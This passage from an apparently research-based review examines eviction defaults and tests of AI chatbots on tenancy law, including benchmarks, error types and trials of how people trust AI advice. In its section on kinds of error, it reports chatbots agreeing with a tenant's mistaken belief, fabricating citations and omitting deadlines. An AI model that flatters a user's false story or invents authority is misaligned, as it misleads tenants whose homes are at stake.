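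Information was also unusually useful to tenants at the time, because a federal moratorium let them stop a nonpayment case if they came to court with a signed form declaring financial hardship from the pandemic. Most tenants today lack that defence.

Tenants who avoided an eviction judgment often still lost their homes. Many cases ended in a consent judgment, a settlement approved by the judge, and 84 percent of those required the tenant to leave. Tenants who complied avoided an eviction record, and nearly all got more time to move than the 24 hours that usually followed an eviction judgment.

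### Travel to court

Some tenants know about the hearing and want to attend but can't easily get there. In *Longer trips to court cause evictions*, Hoffman and Strezhnev estimated the public transit time from each address to the courthouse in nearly 224,000 Philadelphia eviction cases from 2005 to 2021, and tested whether tenants with longer trips defaulted more often.

An extra hour of travel to court raised the chance of default by 3.8 to 8.6 percentage points. Distant neighbourhoods may be poorer or have harsher landlords, but the effect remained when Hoffman and Strezhnev adjusted for neighbourhood income and compared buildings with the same owner. It disappeared during the pandemic, when tenants could attend by video, as would be expected if the trip itself was the problem. It was also absent in public housing, where timing rules are looser. In Harris County, Texas, which has several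 courthouses, Hoffman and Strezhnev compared tenants of the same building whose cases went to different courts, and the effect of an extra ten minutes was about three times as large.

Travel time still accounts for only a small share of defaults in Philadelphia. If every tenant could have reached the court within ten minutes, there would have been 4,125 to 9,246 fewer default evictions over the whole period, or roughly 4 to 8 percent of all defaults.

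In August 2017, the Los Angeles court system went from 8 eviction courthouses to 11, which shortened the trip to court for some tenants and lengthened it for others. *Eviction Reduction via Court Policy?*, published in the newsletter counterfictionals, compares addresses in both groups with addresses whose distance to court did not change. The effects on default evictions were small and mostly not statistically significant, and some went in the wrong direction.

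The change may have been too small. Budget cuts in 2013 had reduced the number of eviction courthouses from 26 to 5, which probably mattered more, but counterfictionals could not study that reduction for lack of data. Another likely explanation is that tenants in Los Angeles can default weeks before any hearing by not filing an answer, whereas tenants in Philadelphia default by missing a hearing. A shorter trip to court does not help tenants who have already defaulted by failing to file.

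AI should be able to help tenants more easily with writing an answer than with travelling to court. Stanford's Rhode Center, which works with the Los Angeles court, reports that many tenants there fail to respond despite having defences that could delay or prevent a move. Its interviews also suggest that the court's notice makes it hard for tenants to understand what is happening and what to do.

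### Why tenants default

The most direct way to learn why tenants default is to ask them. In March 2019, volunteers sat through every session of Massachusetts's Housing Court and recorded 621 defaults. They then knocked on the tenants' doors and interviewed 123 of them for the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute's *The Default Project* (2022). Of those, 106 had never reached the courthouse. Their most common reasons, in order, were:

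1. They had not received the court papers.
2. They had paid what they owed and thought the case was over.
3. Someone, often the landlord or property manager, had told them not to come.
4. They were ill or had a disability.
5. They had the wrong date, time or place.
6. They could not get time off work.
7. They had no childcare.

Nearly 30 percent of the tenants interviewed said they had paid. Their defaults may be the most preventable kind, because after paying they only needed to make sure the case was closed.

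The other 17 tenants reached a courthouse but defaulted anyway. One waited almost an hour on the floor where a court officer had sent him, while the court called his case on a different floor. A second tenant went to the courthouse printed on the summons, but the court was hearing the case elsewhere, so a chatbot that read the summons correctly would also have sent that tenant to the wrong building.

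The survey can't reliably show how common each reason is, because it reached only a fifth of the tenants and door-knocking tends to miss people who have moved out. Tenants may also say they never got the papers rather than admit they ignored them. But some claims of missing papers are probably true. *Eviction Court Outcomes in Philadelphia Differ by Type of Landlord*, by Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that the city's court dismissed only 0.8 percent of cases because the tenant had not received a summons, but it also cites newspaper reporting that some tenants never got a summons that official records listed as delivered.

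No tenant in the Massachusetts list gave hopelessness as the main reason, but other evidence suggests it matters. Larson's 2006 study of about 700 cases, which Hoffman and Strezhnev cite, found more defaults when the landlord claimed unpaid rent. Those cases are often harder to dispute, so tenants may have defaulted because they expected to lose. In Pierce County, however, von Geldern found no clear difference in response rates between cases with and without a claim for money.

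### Defaults that information could prevent

| Reason for default | What information could do |
|---|---|
| Tenant doesn't know about the case | Prevent the default if someone contacts the tenant in time |
| Tenant has paid, or thinks the case is over | Explain that the hearing stands until the landlord or court ends the case |
| Tenant has the wrong date or place | Correct it, if the source is up to date |
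| Tenant can't come because of illness, work, childcare or travel | Explain how to ask for a new date or a remote hearing, which the court may refuse |
| Tenant has moved out | Help limit the debt and the eviction record, but not save the home |
| Tenant sees no point | Change the tenant's mind, if appearing would in fact help |

A chatbot alone can't help tenants who have never heard of their case, because they don't ask about it. Tenants who believe they have settled often don't ask either. Text messages like those in the Philadelphia trial could reach both groups. A chatbot is more likely to help a tenant who has just received a summons and asks whether paying the landlord is enough.

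Tenants who can't come to their hearing also need the court to be flexible. Two of the Massachusetts tenants had a family medical emergency on the morning of the hearing. Both called the court, got no workable alternative and defaulted. Temple Law School's *Reducing Default Judgments in Philadelphia's Landlord-Tenant Court* (2020) recommends two changes that don't require tenants to know anything new: making postponements easier to get, and entering defaults later in the session so that people who arrive late can still be heard.

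AI help might also be useful just after a default. In Massachusetts, a tenant has about 24 hours to ask the court to remove a default before it becomes a judgment, and removing it is harder after that. The court's form does not clearly explain what the tenant has to prove. An AI tool could draft the request the same afternoon, saving time that few legal aid offices can spare. Of the state's default judgments from 2017 to 2019, 93 percent were never removed. But removing a default only reopens the case. More than 80 percent of the 621 tenants probably lost their homes, including some who had the default removed or reached an agreement afterwards.

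Tenants who see no point in going to court are sometimes right, because someone who has already moved, owes the full amount and has no defence may gain little by appearing.

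## Tests of AI models on housing-law questions

A chatbot can prevent a default only if its advice is right for the tenant's court and papers. Researchers usually test this without tenants, by asking a model questions and comparing its replies with an answer key. In 2024, two small models that were not given the statutes did little better than guessing on questions about eviction law. Larger models tested in 2026 got 86 to 91 percent right on a similar test of Colombian law. Such scores probably overstate how well a chatbot would serve a tenant, because the test questions are tidier than what a tenant would write and a correct answer can still leave out what the tenant has to do.

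### Eviction statutes as yes-or-no questions

Zheng, Guha and colleagues built the largest of these tests, Housing Statute QA, for *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025). It has 6,853 yes-or-no questions from a Legal Services Corporation database, for which legally trained researchers had looked up each answer in state law. One question is whether corporate landlords must have a lawyer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which reuses the test, counts 226 groups of questions covering 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The answer varies by place in 183 groups, so knowing the usual American rule is often not enough.

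Zheng and colleagues asked two models the questions alone and then with different texts to read.

| What the model had to read | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 48.2% | 58.8% |
| A general explanation by another AI model | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| A statute found by a search program | 71.7% | 70.3% (best search method) |
| The statute cited in the database | 78.0% | 75.3% |

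Random guessing would get about half the answers right. GPT-4o-mini scored 30 points higher when it was given the correct statute, but most of that gain may not come from the statute itself. It scored 20 points higher when it was instead given an explanation by GPT-3.5, an older model that hadn't seen the statute. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have done badly on the questions alone partly because it answered without working through the issue. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so the top row is a poor guide to the answers a tenant would get today.

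The search program often missed relevant statutes, even though it searched only the law of the right state, which ranged from 10,676 to 155,974 passages. The best method put at least one relevant statute in its top ten results for 69 percent of questions, compared with 41 percent for a standard keyword search. Statutes are hard to find by matching words because they often share few words with the questions they answer.

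GPT-4o-mini got more than a fifth of the questions wrong even when given the cited statute. Some of those errors may come from flaws in the test. Zheng and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no questions and kept the same statutes for all of them, so the supplied text doesn't always contain the answer. The answer key also describes the law as of January 1, 2021, so a model that correctly stated a later change would be marked wrong.

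Mistakes in an answer key can greatly change a system's score. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports a test on unemployment law in all 50 states, in which a research system called STARA scored 83 percent, ahead of two commercial tools for lawyers. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, they found that many were correct answers based on provisions that experts at a federal agency had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's score to 92 percent.

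### Newer models and local law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) is the closest comparison for larger and more recent models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.9 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 85.9 percent. Newer models have since outperformed all three, so these scores may understate what the best chatbots can do now. But the questions cover only Colombian law, and American tenants depend on state and city rules, which models may know less well.

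In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues found signs of this in models from late 2024. They turned 100 Reddit posts from people seeking legal advice, 25 of them about housing, into short scenarios set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each one, name the exact provision that applied and summarize it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual provisions.

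Housing had the highest error rate of the four topics, at 64.9 percent on average across the models, compared with 44.0 percent for employment.

| Housing questions, average of the three models (late 2024) | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 54.7% | 29.3% |
| London | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| Sydney | 78.7% | 61.3% |

The major errors are the better measure of danger to a tenant. In one minor error, a model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, a mistake that would hardly matter to a tenant waiting for the deposit.

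The models seemed to make more errors with laws that covered a smaller area. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, an Australian state, 32 times and made an error every time. For Australia's national employment law, the error rate was 39 percent. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller places. If so, a tenant who relies on a city ordinance could get worse answers than one who relies on a well-known state law. A chatbot that searches the web should be less affected, because it can retrieve the law instead of relying on its training.

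Curran and colleagues also asked each question ten times. The more often a model gave exactly the same reply, the less likely that reply was to be wrong. A tool for tenants could therefore ask the model the same question several times and refer the tenant to a person when the replies differ.

Practical tasks may be easier for models than stating the law. *LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025) gave models control of a web browser and 15 tasks based on legal problems in Quebec. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.1 completed 13 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 12, a difference too small to rank the models with so few tasks. All three explained whether a landlord could raise the rent without notice, found the nearest rental dispute office and filled in a form about a landlord-tenant problem on a mock website. Most of their failures came when searching a database of court cases and booking appointments.

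### Correct answers that are still unsafe

In March 2026 the Tenants' Union of New South Wales tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on a single question (Ross 2026, *AI & tenancy advice*). In the question, a tenant asks when to leave after a landlord who wants to move back in gives 41 days' notice by text message. All three chatbots relied mainly on government websites and correctly said that a text is not usually valid notice.

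Each also made a mistake that could matter. ChatGPT and Copilot implied that the landlord must always give 90 days' notice, but the period is 60 days for a tenant on a current fixed term of six months or less. Gemini got the periods right but said the landlord's evidence had to include a statutory declaration (a formal signed statement), which none of its sources mentioned. A tenant who believed this might contest a valid notice. ChatGPT also seemed to assume that the tenant should next dispute the notice at the state tribunal. Ross says this is rarely the next step, and a tenant there doesn't have to move without a tribunal order. One question can't give an error rate, but these mistakes show that a chatbot can search reliable websites and still get the answer wrong.

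In November 2026, Liang, Lu and colleagues published *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a much larger test on the same state's tenancy law. They assembled 2,000 questions and kept 300 for the final test. Two legal experts judged whether each reply was right in substance, whether the law it cited applied and supported it, and whether the system should have answered. Sometimes the right response was to ask for a missing fact, decline, or refer the tenant to a person. The experts also marked serious failures, such as an unsupported deadline, a dangerous omission, or law from the wrong jurisdiction.

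Every version of the system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the scores don't show how good current chatbots are. The useful comparison is between the basic version, which already searched a collection of tenancy law, and the version with every safeguard.

| Llama 3.1 8B, tested in 2026 | Basic version | All safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Right in substance | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Legal claims fully supported by the cited source | 70.2% | 92.0% |
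| Right choice to answer, ask, decline or refer | 68.3% | 88.7% |
| Serious failure | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Met every requirement | 58.7% | 82.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have scored the two versions about equally, even though the basic version failed seriously in one out of five replies. At least 24% of its replies were correct in substance but broke some other requirement.

Liang and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time. Filtering out law for the wrong place or type of tenancy reduced serious failures from 20.7 to 15.7 percent. Building the reply from selected evidence reduced them to 11.7 percent, and checking each claim against its source reduced them to 8.0 percent. The system's score for asking or declining when appropriate stayed at about 69 percent until the last step, which made it choose explicitly between answering, asking, declining and referring. Better sources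 alone may therefore not make a chatbot ask for the facts it needs.

The full version did worst on questions about ending a tenancy and disputes, the topic closest to eviction, where 75.9 percent of its replies met every requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simpler than many real renters' accounts.

### What tidy questions leave out

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* by Lou and Shin (June 2026) addresses that last problem. They argue that legal tests measure how a model performs after a lawyer has already done much of the work. A test question presents the relevant facts in a sensible order, without distractions, and makes clear what stage the case has reached. Lou and Shin call answering such a question "legal reasoning" and preparing it "lawyering". A score on prepared questions is therefore an upper bound on what a model can do. People without lawyers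 have to describe their own problem, so the performance they get is closer to a lower bound.

Curran and colleagues based their test on real posts from people seeking help, but they rewrote each post as one or two neutral sentences and a single question before giving it to any model.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that people without lawyers describe their cases differently than lawyers do. Lou and Shin cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks, who reported court papers that were hard to read, left out important facts or buried them in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges also rated claims written by lay people lower than claims lawyers wrote from the same facts.

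The second claim is that models do worse with this kind of writing. Studies of general language models have found that they can overlook facts in the middle of a long text and lose accuracy when a question contains typing errors. In one study, models filled in a missing fact with an assumption 41.1 percent of the time. Another found that training models to reason made them on average 24 percent worse at declining questions they could not answer. Lou and Shin conclude that models with better test scores may help lawyers more than people without lawyers, so the gap between the two groups could widen as models improve.

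They tried a small experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a test based on law school exams. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. Lou and Shin damaged the questions in three ways:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word.
- They added 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery both before and after the question.
- They inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

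Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed. More typing errors did not always mean a lower score, however.

The experiment is too small and artificial to show how much worse tenants would fare. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so chance could explain some of the changes in ranking. Few tenants would mistype every fourth word, as in the experiment, and all three models are small. Lou and Shin present the results as a starting point and draw no firm conclusions.

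None of the three changes removed a fact or added a mistaken belief, which is a more important limitation because those two problems seem most dangerous for tenants. A chatbot could handle bad spelling and still give the wrong deadline because the tenant never said which state they live in. It could also ask for the missing fact, but a test with one fixed question can't measure that. So the criticism of existing tests is convincing, but the prediction of a widening gap remains untested.

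*LexPilot* (October 2026) uses Chinese civil cases to test whether models ask lay people for missing facts. In a preliminary study, eight law students and eight other students each read about real cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The two groups' messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6 percent of the key details and the others 68.1 percent. Tenants know their own cases better than these students knew a stranger's, but they may still leave out key details, even from a long message, because they don't know which ones matter.

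### Letting coded rules decide

Another approach uses a language model to read the tenant's story and a separate program to apply the law. *Logical Lease Litigation* (Sehgal and Liu, 2025) describes LogicLease, a system that does this for rental disputes in New York State. A Llama model turns the story into a short list of facts. A program written in Prolog, a language for logical rules, then works out the result and prints the relevant laws. Sehgal and Liu wrote the rules by hand, in about 500 lines of code, based on the state's guide to renters' rights.

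In one test case, a landlord wants to evict a disabled tenant from a rent-stabilized apartment in Albany so that the owner can move in. The model records the reason for the eviction, the tenant's disability and the fact that no court has ruled. A coded rule protects disabled tenants from this kind of eviction, so LogicLease reports that the eviction would be unlawful. ChatGPT and Gemini both got this case wrong.

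Sehgal and Liu report that LogicLease reached the right result in all ten test cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini failed on three. The paper cites versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2023 and 2024. These results are weak evidence that LogicLease is more accurate. A system that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten cases right about once in 18 tries, and a difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. Sehgal and Liu also chose and shortened the cases themselves, invented some of them, and checked the results against handbooks and online forums such as Reddit.

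The design has advantages that don't depend on this score. The Prolog program can't invent a statute, it gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, and a lawyer can read and correct a faulty rule. But somebody has to update the rules when the law changes, and the result is wrong if the list of facts is wrong. If the Albany tenant had not mentioned his disability, the program would not have applied the rule that protected him.

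LogicLease partly deals with this by letting users answer a series of questions instead of writing out their story. The questions are based on the facts the rules need, so tenants don't have to guess what matters. The rule-based form-filling tools described earlier have the same strength, but the language model also lets tenants start in their own words.

### Kinds of error

In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that researchers should check every claim a model makes that could change what a person does. The law behind the claim must exist, be in force, apply in the right place and at the right stage of the case, and support it. They list eight overlapping ways a claim can fail. Six kinds of error account for most of the danger to tenants.

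| Error | Example in an eviction case |
|---|---|
| Wrong jurisdiction | A Boston tenant who filed no written answer hears that the case is lost, as it could be in Los Angeles |
| Outdated law | A chatbot gives a California tenant five court days to answer, the limit before the state doubled it |
| Missed deadline | A tenant with a summons asks about a leaking ceiling and gets advice on requesting repairs, but no warning that an answer is due |
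| Fabricated citation | A draft answer relies on a court decision about withheld rent that does not exist |
| Agreement with the user's mistaken story | A tenant says the hearing is off because the rent is paid, and the chatbot agrees |
| Failure to ask for the decisive fact | A chatbot gives a notice period without asking how long the tenant's fixed term is |

Fabricated citations get the most attention, partly because some have reached court. How often they occur depends heavily on the model and on whether it can look up the law. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 27 questions about Ontario's tenancy law. Without the statute, 81 percent of the model's citations were to provisions that don't exist. With a search program, the figure fell to zero, because the system could cite only provisions from the text it had found. But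 the best version still scored only 0.48 out of 1 for citing the right provision, on a scale that gave half credit for the right section but the wrong subsection.

The larger models that Curran and colleagues tested in late 2024 cited a nonexistent law in only 0.5 percent of replies. Far more often, they cited a real law but got the section or its meaning wrong. A tenant who checks only that the law exists would miss nearly all of these errors.

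A citation can also make a bad answer look better. *HARVE* (2026), a study of the models that developers use to grade other models' answers, includes a constructed example about a tenant who withheld rent. Two answers share a structure and legal style, but one adds fabricated or unsupported legal authority, including a supposed Pennsylvania court decision. Someone without legal training could easily think the answer with the added authority is the more careful one.

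Tests need specially designed questions to reveal whether a model relies on outdated law or agrees with a false story. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (July 2026) includes such questions for European and Saudi data protection law. It records separately whether a model invents an article, cites a repealed one or agrees with a false statement. GPT-OSS-120B answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and gave fabricated citations, which include real but wrong articles, in 24 percent, although it could always say it was unsure. A housing version could usefully ask whether a tenant who has paid may skip the hearing, since the belief that payment ends the case was one of the main reasons for default in Massachusetts.

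An omitted deadline is harder to catch because every sentence in the reply may be true. The tenant with the leaking ceiling might get excellent advice on repairs but lose by default the following week because the reply didn't mention the deadline. A test finds this error only if markers also check for what the reply should have included, as Liang and colleagues did.

### A worked example: how long to answer

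Suppose a tenant writes, "I got eviction papers. How long do I have to answer?" The tenant hasn't said where they live, whether the papers are a landlord's notice or a court summons, or how the papers arrived. If the papers arrived on Monday, August 3, 2026, the California and Washington rules described earlier lead to very different replies.

| Place and papers | How they arrived | Right reply |
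|---|---|---|
| California, notice to pay or leave | Any valid method | Three days to pay or leave, but nothing to file with the court yet |
| California, summons and complaint | Handed to the tenant | 10 court days, so answer by August 17 |
| California, summons and complaint | Posted at the home and mailed the same day | 10 calendar days plus 10 court days, so answer by August 27 |
| Washington, notice about unpaid rent | Any valid method | 14 days to pay or leave, but nothing to file with the court yet |
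| Washington, summons | Handed to the tenant | Seven days, so respond by August 10, even if the court has no record of the case |

A reply of "usually 10 days" would sound reasonable but be unsafe in most of these situations, and refusing to answer would also be a failure. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a tenant who asks how long they have to file a claim over broken heating. They mark down a general answer of "30 days" because no law supports it without a location, and a flat refusal because it withholds help the chatbot could safely give. They prefer that the chatbot say the deadline varies, offer to explain the usual steps, and ask where the tenant lives and when the tenant gave notice of the problem.

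A good first reply about the eviction papers would ask for the state and city, the title at the top of the first page, and how and when the papers arrived. It should also warn the tenant that the deadline may be only days away and that the summons, if there is one, should state it. Once the tenant replies, the chatbot can look up the current rule and give a date, which is easier to act on than a number of court days.

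A guessed deadline is most dangerous when it is too late. A tenant in Spokane, Washington, who is given California's deadline of 10 court days would respond on August 17, a week after Washington's deadline.

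## Experiments with people who use AI for legal problems

Even a correct chatbot reply helps only if the tenant has given the right facts, believes the answer and acts on it. In experiments on how people respond to AI advice, lay people were at least as willing to act on legal advice from AI as from a lawyer, and trained caseworkers did worse with a wrong AI suggestion than with no help. No randomized trial appears to have reported whether AI help changes how a tenancy dispute ends.

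### Lay trust in AI advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered those in their own field. Participants in the first two experiments read half the questions with the AI's answer and half with a lawyer's. They rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

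| Experiment | AI advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 (no significant difference) |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for AI advice was small, and may be partly because the lawyers were unpaid and the researchers had asked them to be brief. More importantly, people felt confident about both kinds of advice, even when they knew that some of it came from an AI model. In the third experiment, 110 other people told the two kinds of advice apart more often than they would have by guessing.

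Schneiders and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was right, and some of their examples suggest that confidence is a poor guide to quality. In one example, a council told a homeowner to replace a planned metal fence with a basic timber one. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply with the council. Someone who trusted that answer could have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

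In another example, a tenant's landlord had agreed to a dog but now threatens eviction under a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o answered that the spoken promise might count if the tenant could prove it, and suggested contacting the housing charity Shelter. The lawyer thought the argument would be hard to win and said the outcome could depend on whether the lease required changes to be in writing. The AI's answer was easier to act on, but it didn't mention this clause, which the tenant most needed to check.

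These participants only read finished advice about other people's problems, so the results measure trust in the advice rather than use of it. But many tenants may be willing to use such advice. In an earlier survey cited by Schneiders and colleagues, 58 percent of lay people were willing to ask an AI model about tenancy law, compared with 25 percent for civil disputes.

Trust would matter less if people could recognize a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with difficult questions that were not about law. When the AI gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people answered correctly 67.2 percent of the time if the AI was right and 21.8 percent if it was wrong. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions. Most people had got each one wrong in a pilot study,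 so the wrong answers probably seemed natural. Eviction law also has questions where the wrong answer seems natural. For example, many tenants in the Massachusetts default survey had assumed that paying the rent ended the case.

### From a model's knowledge to a user's decision

A large medical trial suggests how much can go wrong when people have to describe the problem themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their usual methods, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent, which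 was worse than the comparison group, and they were no better than that group at choosing the right level of care. In conversations with users, the models named a relevant condition only about 69 percent of the time, partly because users left out details. Users then had to choose among several suggestions, most of them wrong, and often didn't include the right one in their answers. More of the drop in accuracy therefore came from users leaving out relevant conditions the models had named than from the models failing to name them.

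Tenants might lose less than these participants did. A tenant can photograph a summons instead of describing it, and the summons often contains the deadline and the type of case. A chatbot can also write the defence into a draft answer, so the tenant doesn't have to remember it and pick it out from a list. The alternative to AI is probably also weaker in law than in medicine, because people in the medical trial could find good health information with an ordinary search, while court websites rarely appear in searches for legal help.

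Legal problems are also harder in other ways. The medical participants were given every relevant fact in writing and still left some out. A tenant first has to work out which facts matter, such as whether the server handed over the papers or posted them. The tenant may also have to use the advice while negotiating with the landlord's lawyer in a hallway, which takes more than a well-drafted answer.

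Newer models could reduce the loss by asking better questions, but many may not ask them unprompted. In a preliminary test for *LexPilot*, researchers gave three models requests for legal advice that lacked essential facts. The models pointed out the missing information in only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of replies, and in 34.4 to 41.3 percent they simply predicted how the court would rule.

In the main test, models from 2026 had to ask a question. Claude Opus 5 did best, asking at least one useful question in 74 percent of cases. Even with such questions, models predicted court decisions about 24 percent less well on average than when they had the full story from the start. Another AI model played the user, and real users might do worse. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models, the simulated patients also did better than real people.

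### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

Many tenants get help from a caseworker at a nonprofit, who might catch a chatbot's mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well caseworkers do this, run with Nava, a company that builds digital tools for public services. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about realistic clients. The questions covered food stamps, not housing, and were difficult because the researchers had based them on errors that government staff make.

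The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how often the chatbot was wrong. Caseworkers without help got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was right 53 to 73 percent of the time scored 57 percent, and those with a nearly perfect one scored 76 percent.

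Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but its individual mistakes did harm. For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could compare the effects of wrong and right suggestions.

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
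| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

On the easy questions, wrong suggestions worsened answers much more than right ones improved them. By a rough calculation from these figures, a chatbot would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time to improve answers to easy questions, but only about 17 percent of the time for hard ones. The 80 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only four questions.

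If tenants respond in the same way, AI help is most likely to be useful where they know least, such as in choosing defences. It is riskier for facts they could have got right on their own, such as a hearing date printed on the summons. A tool could avoid this problem by telling tenants to follow the summons whenever it differs from the tool's answer.

The caseworkers also couldn't judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its true accuracy was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also rejected good suggestions, and answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right. Making a chatbot more accurate may therefore help less than its test scores imply, unless users also have a way to tell when it is right.

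Caseworkers might catch more errors in real work than they did in the trial. The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, and they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. A caseworker with a client's home at stake could look up the rule. Still, the result suggests that experience alone doesn't ensure that a person will notice a mistake.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary by Chen, Esposito and colleagues that Nava published, reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This seems to be a relative gain, since caseworkers with any chatbot scored 21 percentage points higher than those without one. The gain comes from the fixed suggestions, not from people using Nava's actual chatbot, which answered 85 percent of the trial's questions correctly.

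Nava also tested the real chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organizations. About 65 percent of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. The chatbot's replies were at a late high school reading level, above the recommended eighth-grade level, so caseworkers would often have needed to simplify them for clients.

### Legal aid staff and court reviewers

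Legal aid lawyers know more about eviction law than general caseworkers do, but the main study of AI use in legal aid did not measure accuracy. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and ran a month-long field study with 91. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude and the legal AI assistant CoCounsel (Law360, *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*). By the end, 90 percent of participants said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium or high gain (Law360, *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*).

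People can misjudge their own productivity. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a randomized trial in which experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent more productive, when they had taken 19 percent longer. Chien and Kim's results are therefore better evidence that legal aid staff liked the tools than that the tools let them help more tenants.

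Chien and Kim see more potential in legal aid lawyers designing and directing AI tools for the public than in the lawyers using AI themselves. Tools for the public could reach people the lawyers have no time to see, whereas a lawyer who works faster can take only a few more cases.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how accurately reviewers checked requests for default judgment with and without an AI tool that cited passages for them to check. The requests seem to have come from debt collection cases, since one requirement was proof that the person had agreed to the debt. With the tool, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 percent, and reviewers worked 24 to 34 percent faster.

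People may have worked well with this tool partly because of its citations. A reviewer who doubts a result can read the cited passage, while Nava's caseworkers had to rely on what they already knew. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations would make caseworkers more accurate too. Citations might help a tenant less, because checking that a statute applies is harder than checking that a document contains a signature.

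Another safeguard is to have a second person check every answer. Citizens Advice, a British charity, piloted Caddy, an AI tool for its advisers, in six local offices. A supervisor had to review each AI response, and clients always spoke to a person, according to Stanford Law School. The pilot measured accuracy, time saved and advisers' opinions, which don't show whether clients solved their problems.

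### What no trial has yet tested

No randomized trial appears to have reported how AI help affects any outcome of a tenancy dispute, including whether tenants answer the case, lose by default, receive an eviction judgment, owe less money or keep their homes. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (November 2026) also describes the effect of chatbots on access to justice as unclear, citing anecdotes of people who used AI successfully and others for whom it ended in disaster.

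To fill this gap, researchers have to give people a chatbot and then follow what happens to them. In 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech organization that combines a law firm with a nonprofit advice service, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4. The resulting study, *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), examined what people asked, which is useful for designing a service but can't show whether the answers helped.

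The closest trial to the missing one is in Southwark, a London borough. The council identifies residents who might benefit from housing advice and offers a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot called Housing Helper. The other half get the usual services. The chatbot assesses a resident's situation, gives advice from sources such as Shelter and Citizens Advice, and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial covers about 9,000 households, according to Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. In February 2026 recruitment was about to start and final results were due in spring 2027, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*.

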